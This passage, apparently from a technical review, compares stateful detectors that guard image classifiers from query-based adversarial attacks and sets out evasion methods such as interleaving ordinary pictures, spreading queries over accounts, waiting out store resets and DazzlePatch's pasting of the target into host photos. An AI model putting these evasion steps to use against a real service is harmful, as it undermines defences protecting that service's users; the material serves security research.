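The detector in *AdvQDet* keeps one query store for all users. It compares learned codes, as the 2019 detector did, and matches two images if the cosine similarity of their codes exceeds 0.95 for small images or 0.9 for large ones. The codes come from the image encoder of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. *AdvQDet* adapts this encoder by training 20 extra input vectors, called prompt tokens, which the encoder receives with each picture.

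Training starts with two randomly altered copies of the same ImageNet picture, which should get similar codes. The loss for one pair is

$$\ell=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(e_i,e_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(e_i,e_k)/\tau)}$$

Here *e*ᵢ and *e*ⱼ are the codes of the two copies, sim is cosine similarity, and the sum covers the images in the training batch. The constant τ controls how heavily the loss weights the most similar images. The loss falls as the codes of the two copies become more similar to each other than to the codes of the other images.

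The designers then use the encoder's gradients to change each copy by up to 8 brightness levels in ways that push the codes apart. They also train the encoder on these disguised pairs, with equal weight. The 2019 encoder was not trained this way, and a learned disguise avoided almost two thirds of its possible detections.

If the encoder still matches two copies after strong noise, OARS has to add even more noise to get an answer, which may make the answers useless. *AdvQDet* reports that none of the six OARS attacks succeeded on any CIFAR-10 or ImageNet picture, with an l-infinity budget of 0.05 and a limit of 100,000 queries. The same attacks succeeded against Blacklight 37% to 100% of the time. In the study's main comparison, the detectors differed only in how they computed similarity, so the encoder probably accounts for most of the gap.

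*AdvQDet* also reports that OARS attacks triggered their first match after 2.94 queries on average, but this figure is weak evidence of resistance to OARS. On CIFAR-10, HSJA's first match came after 2.90 queries with or without OARS, presumably because the attacker had not yet tuned anything. Blacklight first detected OARS-HSJA after 7.28 queries, yet the attack still succeeded every time.

The codes take up more total space than Blacklight's fingerprints, but a large company could store them. The codes for a hundred queries from each of a million users would take up about 191 GB, or half that at lower numerical precision. Comparing one query with a million codes took 2.6 to 8.3 milliseconds on a graphics card.

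### What a stored answer still reveals

AdvQDet considers rejecting a matching query, slowing the user down, returning altered scores or banning the account. It favors returning the stored answer for the most similar earlier query, because this gives the attacker no new information about the classifier and does little harm to an ordinary user.

The stored answers disable the search without alerting the attacker. NES weights each noise pattern by the difference between the scores of two noisy copies. If both copies match the same earlier query, they get the same score, so the pair adds nothing to the gradient estimate. In HSJA, every copy gets the same label, so the average of the noise patterns points in a random direction.

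But an attacker who sees class probabilities could recognise a stored answer. Two different images will almost never get the same probabilities to several decimal places, so an attacker who gets identical numbers for two noisy copies can tell that the detector matched them. OARS could count these repeats instead of rejections and tune its noise as before.

An attacker who sees only labels would have to infer matches statistically. Near the decision boundary, the model's real answers to noisy copies of an image should include both labels, so 20 identical labels suggest that either the detector matched the copies or the image is further from the boundary than the attacker thought. The attacker would need more queries to tell which, but the detector would still leak some information.

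The attacker may not need to know which queries the detector matched. The trained attacks of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues usually beat a detector that used a fixed matching radius and returned misleading labels instead of rejections. This result suggests that AdvQDet depends more on its encoder than on hiding its matches.

*AdvQDet* tests two attackers who know more about the encoder. One has the original CLIP encoder but not the trained prompt tokens, and the other has the complete encoder. After each step of the ordinary attack, each attacker takes ten gradient steps to make the next query's code less similar to earlier ones. With the complete encoder, similarity fell slightly but still crossed the detection threshold within the first five queries. *AdvQDet* plots similarity for only the first 50 queries and reports that attacks with the complete encoder took about 100 times as many queries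 to converge. It gives no success rate for these attacks, so it's unclear how well the detector would stop a patient attacker with a copy of the encoder.

### Judging a group of queries together

OARS keeps each new query just far enough from the nearest stored one to avoid detection. *Query Provenance Analysis* presents QPA, a detector that also counts how many loosely similar queries belong together.

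For most images, QPA uses PIHA's hashes. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one, provided their similarity exceeds a low threshold set from 1,000 ordinary pictures. Linked queries form a connected graph, and the score of a graph *G* is the sum of the similarities along its links:

$$\mathrm{PAS}(G)=\sum_{e\in G}\mathrm{weight}(e)$$

If PIHA rejects queries that share 80% of their hashes with a stored one, and OARS finds a spacing at which its queries share only 30%, PIHA answers all of them. QPA links the queries in a graph and adds up the strengths of the links, so the score grows with every query the attacker sends. A graph of 100 such queries has 99 links and scores about 30, while three nearly identical holiday photographs score at most 2. Averaging the links would hide this difference, because each of the attacker's links is weaker.

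QPA uses a statistical outlier test to find graphs with unusually high scores. A small neural network then checks whether their links have the pattern of an attack, in which clusters of noisy copies surround a slowly moving centre. Without this check, precision (the share of flagged queries that belonged to attacks) was 37% in tests with HSJA, compared with an average of 98% for the complete system in its main tests.

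The table shows how often OARS succeeded against QPA.

| Attack | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Square | 7% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| HSJA | 10% | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| QEBA | 6% | 18% | 0% | 8% |
| SurFree | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Boundary | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average is about 4%, compared with 78% for Blacklight and 88% for PIHA. One OARS-NES attack on an ImageNet photograph stopped after 614 attempts because it couldn't find a direction that QPA accepted, even though no two of its queries were similar enough to trigger the usual threshold.

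Most of the attacks that succeeded against QPA probably did so because they needed too few queries for its neural network to examine. The network only examines graphs of more than 15 queries, because smaller ones don't show a clear pattern. *Query Provenance Analysis* attributes the success rates of 20% for Square and 18% for QEBA to CIFAR-10 images on which these attacks succeed within ten queries. Lowering the 15-query limit would catch some of these attacks but would also make the detector less precise.

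QPA clears its graphs every 24 hours, so an attacker can stop just before detection and continue the next day. The designers estimate that this would take 333 days per image. They get this figure by dividing the 6,721 queries that an undisguised attack needs on average by the 20.2 that QPA allows on average before detecting the attack.

That average combines very different attacks. More than half of the total comes from handwritten digits, where NES alone needs 49,570 queries. On CIFAR-10, SurFree needs 167 queries and QPA detects it after about 45, so the same calculation gives about four days, compared with about two years for HSJA on ImageNet.

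Using several accounts doesn't help an attacker evade QPA, because all queries go into the same graphs. When QPA's designers mixed the first 200 queries of four different attacks with ordinary traffic, it found 97% of the attack queries if the attacks targeted the same picture and 94% if they targeted different ones.

### Measuring the angle between changes

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, ignore how far apart queries are and look at the direction of each change. Their detector, GWAD, subtracts each query from the next to get a change δ, then computes the cosine of the angle between successive changes:

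$$\mathrm{DS}=\cos\angle(\delta_{i-1},\delta_i),\qquad \delta_i=x_i-x_{i-1}$$

They call this quantity delta similarity. It takes a predictable value when an attacker estimates a gradient. Suppose HSJA sends three noisy copies of one image, with noise patterns *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random patterns are almost at right angles and have almost the same length, so

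$$\mathrm{DS}=\frac{(u_2-u_1)\cdot(u_3-u_2)}{\|u_2-u_1\|\,\|u_3-u_2\|}\approx\frac{-\|u\|^2}{\sqrt2\,\|u\|\cdot\sqrt2\,\|u\|}=-\frac12$$

NES sends its noise in opposite pairs, *u* and −*u*, which gives about −0.707 instead. The strength of the noise cancels out in both cases, so OARS can make the noise fifty times stronger without changing the angle. Tuning the spacing therefore does not help the attacker.

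The supplement to *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports a mean of −0.494 for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, almost the same as for HSJA's noisy copies. But the values for ordinary images are widely spread, with a standard deviation of about 0.39, while an attack's values cluster at one or a few points. GWAD therefore makes a histogram of the last 256 values and passes it to a small neural network trained on the histograms of six attacks. The network also recognised QEBA and SurFree, which were not in its training data.

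Against GWAD on CIFAR-10, OARS versions of NES, HSJA and QEBA never succeeded, and OARS-Square succeeded 5% of the time. Park and colleagues also ran OARS-NES at four noise strengths. At the strongest, the attack succeeded against Blacklight on 97.5% of images and against PIHA on 84.5%, but GWAD detected it at every strength.

They then tested GWAD against attackers who knew about the angles. Randomly varying the strength of the noise made no difference. Shifting its mean had more effect, but GWAD caught every attack until the shift reached 24% of the image's range of colour values, which already impaired the search. At 30%, HSJA's success rate had dropped to about 62% and NES's to about 10%. An attacker using HSJA might therefore find a shift that avoids some detections without ruining the attack.

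### Interleaved queries and several accounts

GWAD has a simpler weakness. Each angle depends on three consecutive queries, so an attacker can disrupt the angles by putting ordinary pictures between the noisy copies. In Park and colleagues' tests, GWAD still detected every attack with up to 1.5 ordinary pictures per attack query, about 80% of attacks with two, and almost none with ten.

Sending ordinary pictures along with the attack queries adds a modest cost. Sign-Opt, a hard-label attack, needed 2,221 queries on its own and 7,095 with 2.5 ordinary pictures per attack query. At $1.50 per thousand queries, the cost rises from about $3 to $11.

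The order of the queries should matter as much as their number. If the attacker sends two ordinary pictures after every attack query, no three consecutive queries contain more than one attack image, so GWAD never computes an angle from two noisy copies. Its 80% detection rate at this ratio may mean the ordinary pictures were less evenly spaced. In their test with ten ordinary pictures per attack query, Park and colleagues alternated blocks of 100 ordinary pictures with runs of ten attack queries.

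On a busy service, the attacker might not have to send any extra pictures. If GWAD watches a single stream of queries from all customers, other people's pictures will separate the attacker's queries. Keeping a separate stream for each account prevents this, but lets the attacker avoid detection by using several accounts. GWAD needs 258 queries to fill its histogram, so an attacker could send 257 from each account. An undisguised HSJA attack of about 1,000 queries would then need four accounts. In the supplement's tests, GWAD still detected over 99% of attack queries with a histogram of only 16 values. Against that version, the same attack would need about 60 accounts. Park and colleagues did not test attacks that use several accounts.

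Their remedy for interleaving is GWAD+, which passes a query to GWAD only if it resembles one of the last 100 queries. To compare pictures, it shrinks them to 32 by 32 pixels and keeps only the outlines. This restored detection to more than 99% with ten ordinary pictures per attack query. A further extension sorts similar queries into separate channels, and in a preliminary test it detected over 99% of attacks on two images in parallel.

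The screening step brings back two older problems. It stores only a limited number of queries, so an attacker could push each attack query out of memory by sending 100 ordinary pictures before the next one. For an attack of 1,000 queries, that would cost about $150, or about $1,500 if the detector stored 1,000 queries, the longest memory tested. In a shared stream, other customers would supply many of those pictures. The screening step also depends on a similarity threshold, which OARS was designed to find. The tests of GWAD+ used ordinary attacks with interleaved pictures, not OARS.

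### Random matching, then a test of the scores

Lee, Fang and Chang's 2026 detector is designed so that OARS's probes give misleading results. A second test is meant to keep it from blocking ordinary users, so the first test can match queries more readily.

The first phase resembles Blacklight, but its bins for colour values are 80 levels wide instead of 50. It also adds a random element to each value *x*:

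$$\left\lfloor\frac{(x+s)\bmod N}{q}\right\rfloor+B,\qquad \Pr(B=1)=\frac{1}{w}\cdot\frac{x\bmod q}{q}$$

Here *s* is a secret salt, *N* is the range of colour values, *q* is the bin width and *w* is the window length. The detector draws *B*, which is either 0 or 1, separately for each value. With windows of 20 values, about one value in 40 moves up a bin, which changes roughly four windows in ten. The detector then compares a random selection of windows with those it has stored.

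As a result, two queries at the same spacing may match one time and not the next. This interferes with bisection, because OARS settles on weaker noise when a batch passes by luck. Lee and colleagues observed this effect with OARS-HSJA on CIFAR-10, where the attacker settled on noise of up to 14.9 brightness levels without random rounding and 13.7 with it. They report that the lower value was too weak to avoid detection. Against Blacklight, the attacker settled on 6.5.

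The second phase looks for a trend in the classifier's scores. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the score of the original class tends to drift as the attack proceeds. When the first phase has collected at least 15 similar queries, the detector takes their scores for the class predicted for the first one and applies the Ljung–Box test:

$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^{\,2}}{n-k}$$

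In this formula, *n* is the number of queries, ρ̂ₖ is the correlation between scores *k* queries apart, and *h* is the largest gap considered. The detector reports an attack when independent scores would have less than a 2.5% chance of producing a *Q* at least as high as the one observed. It can run this test even if customers see only labels, because the service always has the scores.

This phase greatly reduced false alarms. In the experiment where Blacklight flagged nearly all the camera stills, the new detector flagged all 100 attack sequences on each dataset and none of the 300 harmless ones. However, an attacker who knows that the detector tests for a trend might hide it. Within one round of NES, the noisy copies don't depend on each other's answers, so their scores should show little drift. NES was not among the five attacks evaluated. An attacker could also shuffle each round's queries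 or add harmless variations of the same picture.

### OARS in the 2026 re-test

Lee and colleagues ran OARS versions of HSJA and Boundary on 20 images from each dataset, with a limit of 50,000 queries. They tested only the first phase of their detector. The table compares their results with those of Feng and colleagues.

| Test | HSJA, CIFAR-10 | Boundary, CIFAR-10 | HSJA, ImageNet | Boundary, ImageNet |
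|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, 2023 | 82% | 98% | 50% | 38% |
| Blacklight, 2026 | 0% | 0% | 35% | 55% |
| New detector, first phase, 2026 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ImageNet figures for Blacklight are compatible with the earlier ones. With 20 images, 35% is seven successes and 55% is eleven, so differences of 15 to 17 points could easily be due to chance. But chance can't explain the CIFAR-10 results, because 20 failures in a row would be practically impossible if HSJA's true success rate were 82%.

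The attacks seem to have been much weaker in the re-test. Without a defence, Lee and colleagues' HSJA took about 20,000 to 24,000 queries and their Boundary attack 30,000 to 35,000. *Query Provenance Analysis* measured 1,246 for HSJA and 605 for Boundary on CIFAR-10. The lower query limit probably matters less than this difference suggests. On ImageNet, the successful Boundary attacks against Blacklight took 41,073 queries on average, with a standard deviation of 2,128, so few can have come close to 50,000.

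A stricter limit on the size of the change could explain both the slow attacks and the failures. Lee and colleagues don't state a perturbation budget for this test, but they say OARS produced adversarial examples with too much noise to be useful. Feng and colleagues accepted any image within a normalised distance of 0.05.

The noise settings may also have contributed. Random noise of up to 6.5 pixel levels moves a CIFAR-10 image by an l2 distance of about 0.8, while Feng and colleagues searched distances from 1 to 2 for HSJA. Weaker noise moves fewer copies across the decision boundary. The classifiers also differed in their accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 85% in the re-test and about 92% in the earlier work.

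The CIFAR-10 test can't show that the new detector resists OARS better than Blacklight, because the attacks never succeeded against either. The ImageNet test is better evidence, because the same attacks sometimes beat Blacklight. But they were tried only 20 times against the new detector, and 20 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The complete detector should also be more lenient than the part tested, because it acts only when its second phase also detects an attack.

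### Gaps in the four evaluations

All four detectors did well against OARS, but OARS was designed to attack detectors that compare pairs of queries. The table shows what else the four detectors' designers tested.

| Detector | Attacker who knows the new design | Distance measure | Similar ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQDet | knows the encoder; no success rate given | l-infinity | not tested |
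| QPA | long pauses and larger steps, discussed but not run | l2, except for NES | 0.23% of video frames flagged |
| GWAD | interleaved pictures and altered noise | l2 | 18% of similar film frames flagged |
| Two-phase | OARS, against the first phase only | not stated | no sequence of camera stills flagged |

The distance measure can change the result because it determines which attacks work well. An l-infinity budget lets Square Attack change every colour value by the maximum allowed, while an l2 budget forces it to concentrate its changes. Ali and colleagues note that robustness is generally harder to achieve under l-infinity, so the l2 results for QPA and GWAD don't show how well they would perform under l-infinity.

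GWAD's false positive rate depends strongly on the source of the images. It flagged none of the street scenes from a moving car and 1.29% of aerial night-time images, but almost one in five consecutive film frames of people's heads. Blacklight and PIHA flagged more of those frames, about 25% and 26% respectively. Ali and colleagues later found that AdvQDet had high false positive rates on some collections of similar-looking pictures.

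None of the four evaluations reports random restarts. If every restart had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 89% of the time. The real gain should be smaller, because an attack tends to succeed on the same easy images each time. When Ali and colleagues re-ran OARS-Square on 200 ImageNet photographs, four restarts raised its success rate from 4% to 7% against QPA and left it at 0% against AdvQDet.

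## 2026: hiding the target inside unrelated pictures

OARS rarely succeeded against AdvQDet, QPA or GWAD, but it may have been the wrong attack to test them with. Ali and colleagues studied the three detectors in a paper published in June 2026 in the new Findings track of CVPR, a computer-vision conference. They used the ordinary Square Attack and a new method, DazzlePatch, which pastes the middle of the target picture into a different unrelated picture for every query.

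According to the study, the papers on all three detectors claim complete robustness to OARS, but only *AdvQDet* reported a 0% attack success rate throughout. A few OARS attacks had succeeded against the other two detectors.

In all the new tests, the attacker saw the model's scores, and any wrong class counted as a success. The ImageNet tests used 200 photographs that the classifier normally gets right.

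### Why OARS stalled

Ali and colleagues first ran OARS-Square with 700 queries per photograph. AdvQDet flagged all but three queries in each run (99.57%), and no attack succeeded, even after four restarts. OARS had used the three unflagged queries trying to work out how many squares to change at once. Every later probe collided with an earlier query, so the search could not find a setting that worked.

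Against QPA, OARS-Square succeeded on 4% of photographs, or 7% with four restarts. But untuned Square Attack, with a fixed 150 squares per query, succeeded on 59.5% in a single run. The tuning seems to have made the attack worse. This may be because QPA doesn't check a group of linked queries until it has more than 15 members. OARS's first probes would then pass however similar they were, and the attacker would choose too few squares.

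### The middle of one picture in the border of another

DazzlePatch works as follows on an image of 224 by 224 pixels:

1. The attacker cuts out the middle of the target picture, a square of 160 or 170 pixels a side. This is 51% or 58% of the picture.
2. The attacker picks a host picture that it hasn't yet used in this run and pastes the target's middle over the host's middle.
3. Square Attack changes several squares within the pasted part, and the attacker sends the composite to the classifier.
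4. If the scores move the right way, the attacker keeps the change. The next query uses a new host.
5. Once the classifier gets a composite wrong, the attacker keeps going and tries to raise its confidence in the wrong class.
6. After 700 queries, the attacker puts the target's original border back and submits the result.

If *x* is the target, δₜ the current change and *h*ₜ the host, the query is

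$$q_t=m\odot(x+\delta_t)+(1-m)\odot h_t$$

Here *m* is 1 for values in the middle and 0 for values in the border, and ⊙ multiplies the images value by value. The composite *q*ₜ is far outside the perturbation budget, because its border comes from another photograph. Restoring the border at the end gives

$$x'=m\odot(x+\delta)+(1-m)\odot x=x+m\odot\delta$$

The finished image differs from the target only in the middle. Square Attack never changes a value there by more than ε, so the image meets the l-infinity budget. The budget applies only to the finished image.

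This is a form of query blinding, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019. The blinding function pastes the middle into a host, and the choice of host replaces the random seed. To interpret the answer, the attacker assumes that a change that misleads the classifier inside many different borders will also mislead it inside the original border.

The 2019 disguises usually disrupted the search because they altered the same pixels that the attacker was testing. DazzlePatch varies only the surrounding pixels. These still affect the scores, so against AdvQDet the attacker tests each change in three host pictures and combines the results. The attacker can therefore try about 233 changes in a run of 700 queries.

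The last step can undo the attack, because a composite may get the wrong label due to its border, and the original border contains further evidence for the correct class. Raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong class gives the attacker a margin of safety. In a comparison with the same random seed, Ali and colleagues found that DazzlePatch succeeded against AdvQDet on 21% of photographs when it raised this confidence and 13.5% when it did not.

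The hosts have to be pictures of real things. When the border was random noise, AdvQDet flagged 99.57% of queries and the attack succeeded on only 5% of photographs. AdvQDet's encoder responds little to meaningless patterns and mainly to the middle of the image. Picture quality also matters. In a run of 900 queries, AdvQDet flagged 97% of composites when the hosts were enlarged CIFAR-10 images and 45% when they were photographs from Open Images, a large public collection.

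The main tests used 993 Open Images photographs labelled "snowmobile" or "snowplow". Their backgrounds are more alike than those of randomly chosen photographs, which should have made detection easier.

### Success against AdvQDet

The table shows the share of photographs on which each attack had succeeded after a given number of runs. Once an attack succeeded on a photograph, the researchers left that photograph out of later runs. They raised the budget when progress stalled. The last column gives the results for a version of AdvQDet that also crops each query at random.

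| Runs | Budget | Square, 170 squares | DazzlePatch | DazzlePatch, random cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 14% | 21% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 23% | 34.5% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 24.5% | 39% | 21.5% |
| 16 | up to 0.07 | 31% | 54% | 35% |
| 22 | up to 0.09 | 49% | 75.5% | 49% |

DazzlePatch's 39% is the fair comparison with *AdvQDet*'s 0%, because both used a budget of 0.05. A budget of 0.09 lets each colour value move by about 23 brightness levels instead of about 13. DazzlePatch succeeded on 151 photographs: 78 at 0.05, another 30 at 0.07 and the last 43 at 0.09. Ali and colleagues point out that other studies have used larger budgets and that the objects remain easy to recognise, but they acknowledge that success at the original budget was limited.

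With restarts, ten runs succeeded on 39% of the photographs, compared with about 91% if each run had an independent 21% chance of success on each photograph. The last five runs succeeded on only nine more photographs. When the first few runs failed on a photograph, the later ones usually failed too.

Square Attack can succeed with almost no search. AdvQDet flagged 99.71% of its queries, all but two per run, but the attack still succeeded on 14% of photographs in one run and 49% within 22 runs. Each restart uses new random stripes, which gives the attack another chance at a lucky guess. With one square per query instead of 170, the attack succeeded on 4.5% of photographs, always with the first query. Ali and colleagues attribute those cases to the classifier, not the detector.

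The difference between the two attacks is therefore DazzlePatch's own contribution. It was 7 percentage points after one run, 14.5 after ten and 26.5 after 22. With 200 photographs, the first difference could be partly due to chance, but the later ones are harder to explain that way.

### Success against QPA

QPA did not need such an elaborate attack. Square Attack with 150 squares per query succeeded more often than DazzlePatch at every stage:

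| Runs | Budget | Square: success | Square: queries flagged | DazzlePatch: success | DazzlePatch: queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 59.5% | 17.2% | 34.5% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 67.5% | 20.1% | 54.5% | 3.5% |
| 10 | up to 0.07 | 88% | 15.4% | 77% | 2.9% |
| 15 | up to 0.09 | 96% | 10.7% | 87.5% | 2.6% |

DazzlePatch's advantage is that it is detected less often. In a first run of 700 queries, QPA would reject about 18 composites, compared with about 120 Square Attack queries. The difference could matter if the service also banned accounts with many rejections.

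Even Square Attack with a single square per query succeeded on 32.5% of photographs, although QPA flagged 98.1% of its queries. If these runs also had 700 queries each, about 13 per run were answered. That is close to the 15 linked queries that QPA allows before it examines a group, so many of these attacks probably succeeded before detection began.

An l2 version of Square Attack succeeded on just 1% of photographs, and Ali and colleagues conclude from this that the choice of distance measure makes a large difference. But the low success rate may come mainly from the smaller change the attack was allowed to make. Its budgets were 0.5 and 1.0. If these are ordinary l2 distances, they are far stricter than the l-infinity budget of 0.05, which allows an l2 change of up to 19.4 on a photograph of this size. The budget in *Query Provenance Analysis*, a normalised l2 distance of 0.05, would also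 correspond to about 19.4.

### What 22 runs require

A restart assumes that the service has emptied its query store. Otherwise, the store would still hold hundreds of composites with the same middle, and a new run's queries would probably match them. Changing accounts wouldn't help, because AdvQDet and QPA keep one store for all users. The collection of 993 host pictures is also too small for a second run without repeats, because one run uses 700 different pictures.

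With QPA's daily resets, 15 runs would take about two weeks, far less than the 333 days its designers had estimated for a patient attacker. *AdvQDet* doesn't specify how often to clear its store. With daily resets, 22 runs would take about three weeks, and the attacker could work on many pictures at the same time. With monthly resets, the same attack would take almost two years. Only the first run's results don't depend on a reset.

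The number of queries is a smaller obstacle. A photograph that goes through all 22 runs takes 22 × 700 = 15,400 queries, not counting the finished image submitted after each run. At $1.50 per thousand, that costs about $23.

Most photographs needed fewer runs. The run-by-run results in the supplement add up to 2,449 runs across the 200 photographs. If every run used all 700 queries, the total was about 1.71 million queries, or about 11,350 for each of the 151 successes. The table gives the average number of queries per success, including those from failed runs, if the attacker stops earlier.

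| Stopping point | Successes | Total queries | Queries per success | Price per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 run | 42 | 140,000 | 3,333 | $5.00 |
| After 10 runs | 78 | 989,800 | 12,690 | $19.03 |
| After 22 runs | 151 | 1,714,300 | 11,353 | $17.03 |

The average falls slightly between 10 and 22 runs because the larger budgets made success easier.

### Telling a stored answer from a real one

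Ali and colleagues state in their diagram of DazzlePatch that the attacker uses only undetected queries to update the attack. Against QPA, the attacker can easily tell which queries were detected, because QPA rejects them. AdvQDet returns a stored answer instead, and the study doesn't explain how the attacker would notice. The published pseudocode contains no check for detection.

The attacker sees scores, so it might still recognise a stored answer when the same numbers come back twice. Rounding the scores would make this harder, and the attacker wouldn't recognise an answer that was first given to another customer.

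Square Attack may not need to detect stored answers. It keeps a change only if the new score is better than the best so far. A stored answer to one of the attacker's own queries can at most equal that best score, so the attack would discard the change anyway. This reasoning is weaker when the attacker combines three answers per change, as DazzlePatch does against AdvQDet, because a good stored answer could then make a poor change look like an improvement.

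If the experiments identified flagged queries by reading the detector's internal decision, the attacker had information that AdvQDet is meant to hide. Testing the attack with only the service's output would show how much this matters. It would matter more if the service returned only labels. Ali and colleagues suggest that DazzlePatch could then use a hard-label search, but they leave this to future work.

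AdvQDet flagged about 41% of DazzlePatch's queries in the first run, roughly 280 of 700. The attack could still succeed because the classifier returned results for the others.

### GWAD and the ordinary Square Attack

Square Attack wasn't among the six attacks that GWAD was trained to recognise. Park and colleagues had tested only its OARS version, which succeeded on 5% of CIFAR-10 images.

Ali and colleagues ran the ordinary version, with one square per query, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They allowed 8,000 queries and filled GWAD's history before the attack began, so that it could detect attacks from the start. They tested both the usual history of 256 angles and a short one of 16.

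| History and budget | Success | Success within GWAD's own limit | Queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 angles, 0.01 | 63.8% | 63.7% | 8.7% |
| 256 angles, 0.05 | 99.8% | 14.9% | 0.7% |
| 16 angles, 0.01 | 59.0% | 58.9% | 42.4% |
| 16 angles, 0.05 | 99.5% | 1.1% | 36.3% |

GWAD's designers had limited the l2 size of the change to 10% of the l2 size of the image. A change that uses the whole l-infinity budget of 0.05 meets this limit only on fairly bright images, with a root-mean-square colour value of at least 0.5. At a budget of 0.01, a value of 0.1 is enough, and nearly every picture reaches that. By the designers' standard, the attack therefore succeeded on about 64% of images rather than 99.8%, which is still far more than the 5% reported for OARS-Square.

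The long history may have helped the attacker. *AdvQDet* measured an average of only 17 queries for Square Attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. If ordinary pictures already filled the history, such a short attack would barely change a histogram of 256 angles. With a histogram of 16 angles, GWAD flagged many more queries, but enough still got through for the attack to succeed.

GWAD also detected Square Attack better when the attack changed several squares at once, as OARS-Square does. The adaptive attack was therefore probably a weaker test of GWAD than the ordinary one.

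### Wrong answers for ordinary users

AdvQDet was the hardest of the three to attack, but Ali and colleagues found that it often matches ordinary images to stored images of a different class, which they counted as false positives. On ImageNet, with the usual similarity threshold of 0.90, this happened to 58% of great white shark images, 30% of grey whale images and 18% of killer whale images, but only 6% of lemon images. They tested 50 images of each class and note that most ImageNet classes may not behave this way.

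The problem was worse in collections where all the pictures look alike. The table gives results for German traffic signs, for which *AdvQDet* uses the stricter threshold of 0.95.

| Traffic sign | False positives at 0.90 | False positives at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 20 | 100% | 33% |
| Speed limit 30 | 91% | 32% |
| Speed limit 80 | 99.5% | 73% |
| Bump ahead | 77% | 40% |
| Turn right ahead | 68% | 7% |
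| Pedestrian | 40% | 13% |
| Stop | 16% | 0.5% |

In a collection of skin photographs, 97% of images of basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, matched images with non-cancerous labels at a threshold of 0.90.

Because AdvQDet returns stored answers, a user who submits a photograph of a cancer could receive the answer for someone else's harmless mole. An attacker could exploit this by submitting a look-alike from another class before the target picture arrives, without altering any pixels.

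The rates can't predict how often this would happen in a real service, because that depends on which pictures are already in the store. Ali and colleagues suggest that retraining the prompt tokens on a particular collection might reduce the errors. Raising the threshold reduces them, as the traffic sign results show, but would let more attack queries through.

### Cropping the border away

DazzlePatch depends on the border, so a defender can try to crop the border out. Ali and colleagues added random resized cropping to AdvQDet, so that it keeps only a random part of each query and enlarges that part to the usual size. This often removes some of the host picture, which makes the composites look more alike. With cropping, AdvQDet flagged 56% of queries in the first run, up from 41%.

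The abstract reports that cropping reduced success rates by "up to 26.5%", which is a difference in percentage points. After 22 runs, the rate fell from 75.5% to 49%, a relative reduction of 35%. At the original budget of 0.05, it fell from 39% to 21.5% after ten runs, a smaller drop in points (17.5) but a larger relative reduction (45%).

An attacker can recover some of the lost success rate by spending more. Ali and colleagues reduced the pasted middle to 130 pixels a side, about a third of the picture, and increased the number of hosts and queries to 5,000. They also tested each change in 20 hosts instead of three. The success rate in a single run rose from 11% to 17%, and AdvQDet flagged only 17% of the queries. But each success took about 29,400 queries on average, counting those in failed runs, up from about 6,400. At $1.50 per thousand queries, the average cost of a success rose from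 about $10 to $44.

Cropping can also remove details the classifier needs to recognise an ordinary picture. The study doesn't report how much the combined defence reduces accuracy, so the effect on the service's users is unclear.

### A proposed standard for tests

Ali and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a stateful detector do five things:

- measure how often it flags ordinary pictures;
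- test it under an l-infinity budget;
- restart the attacks with new random seeds;
- try several realistic perturbation budgets;
- design an attack against the new detector itself.

The Square Attack results support testing simple attacks as well as adaptive ones, since OARS did worse than the ordinary version against both QPA and GWAD. They also support restarts, but the rules for restarting need more detail. In the DazzlePatch tests, the researchers raised the budget over the restarts and sometimes changed the size of the pasted middle, so the final figure combines the effects of more attempts, larger changes and different settings. Reporting a separate sequence for each budget, with the assumed time between resets, would show how much an attacker gains from waiting and retrying alone.
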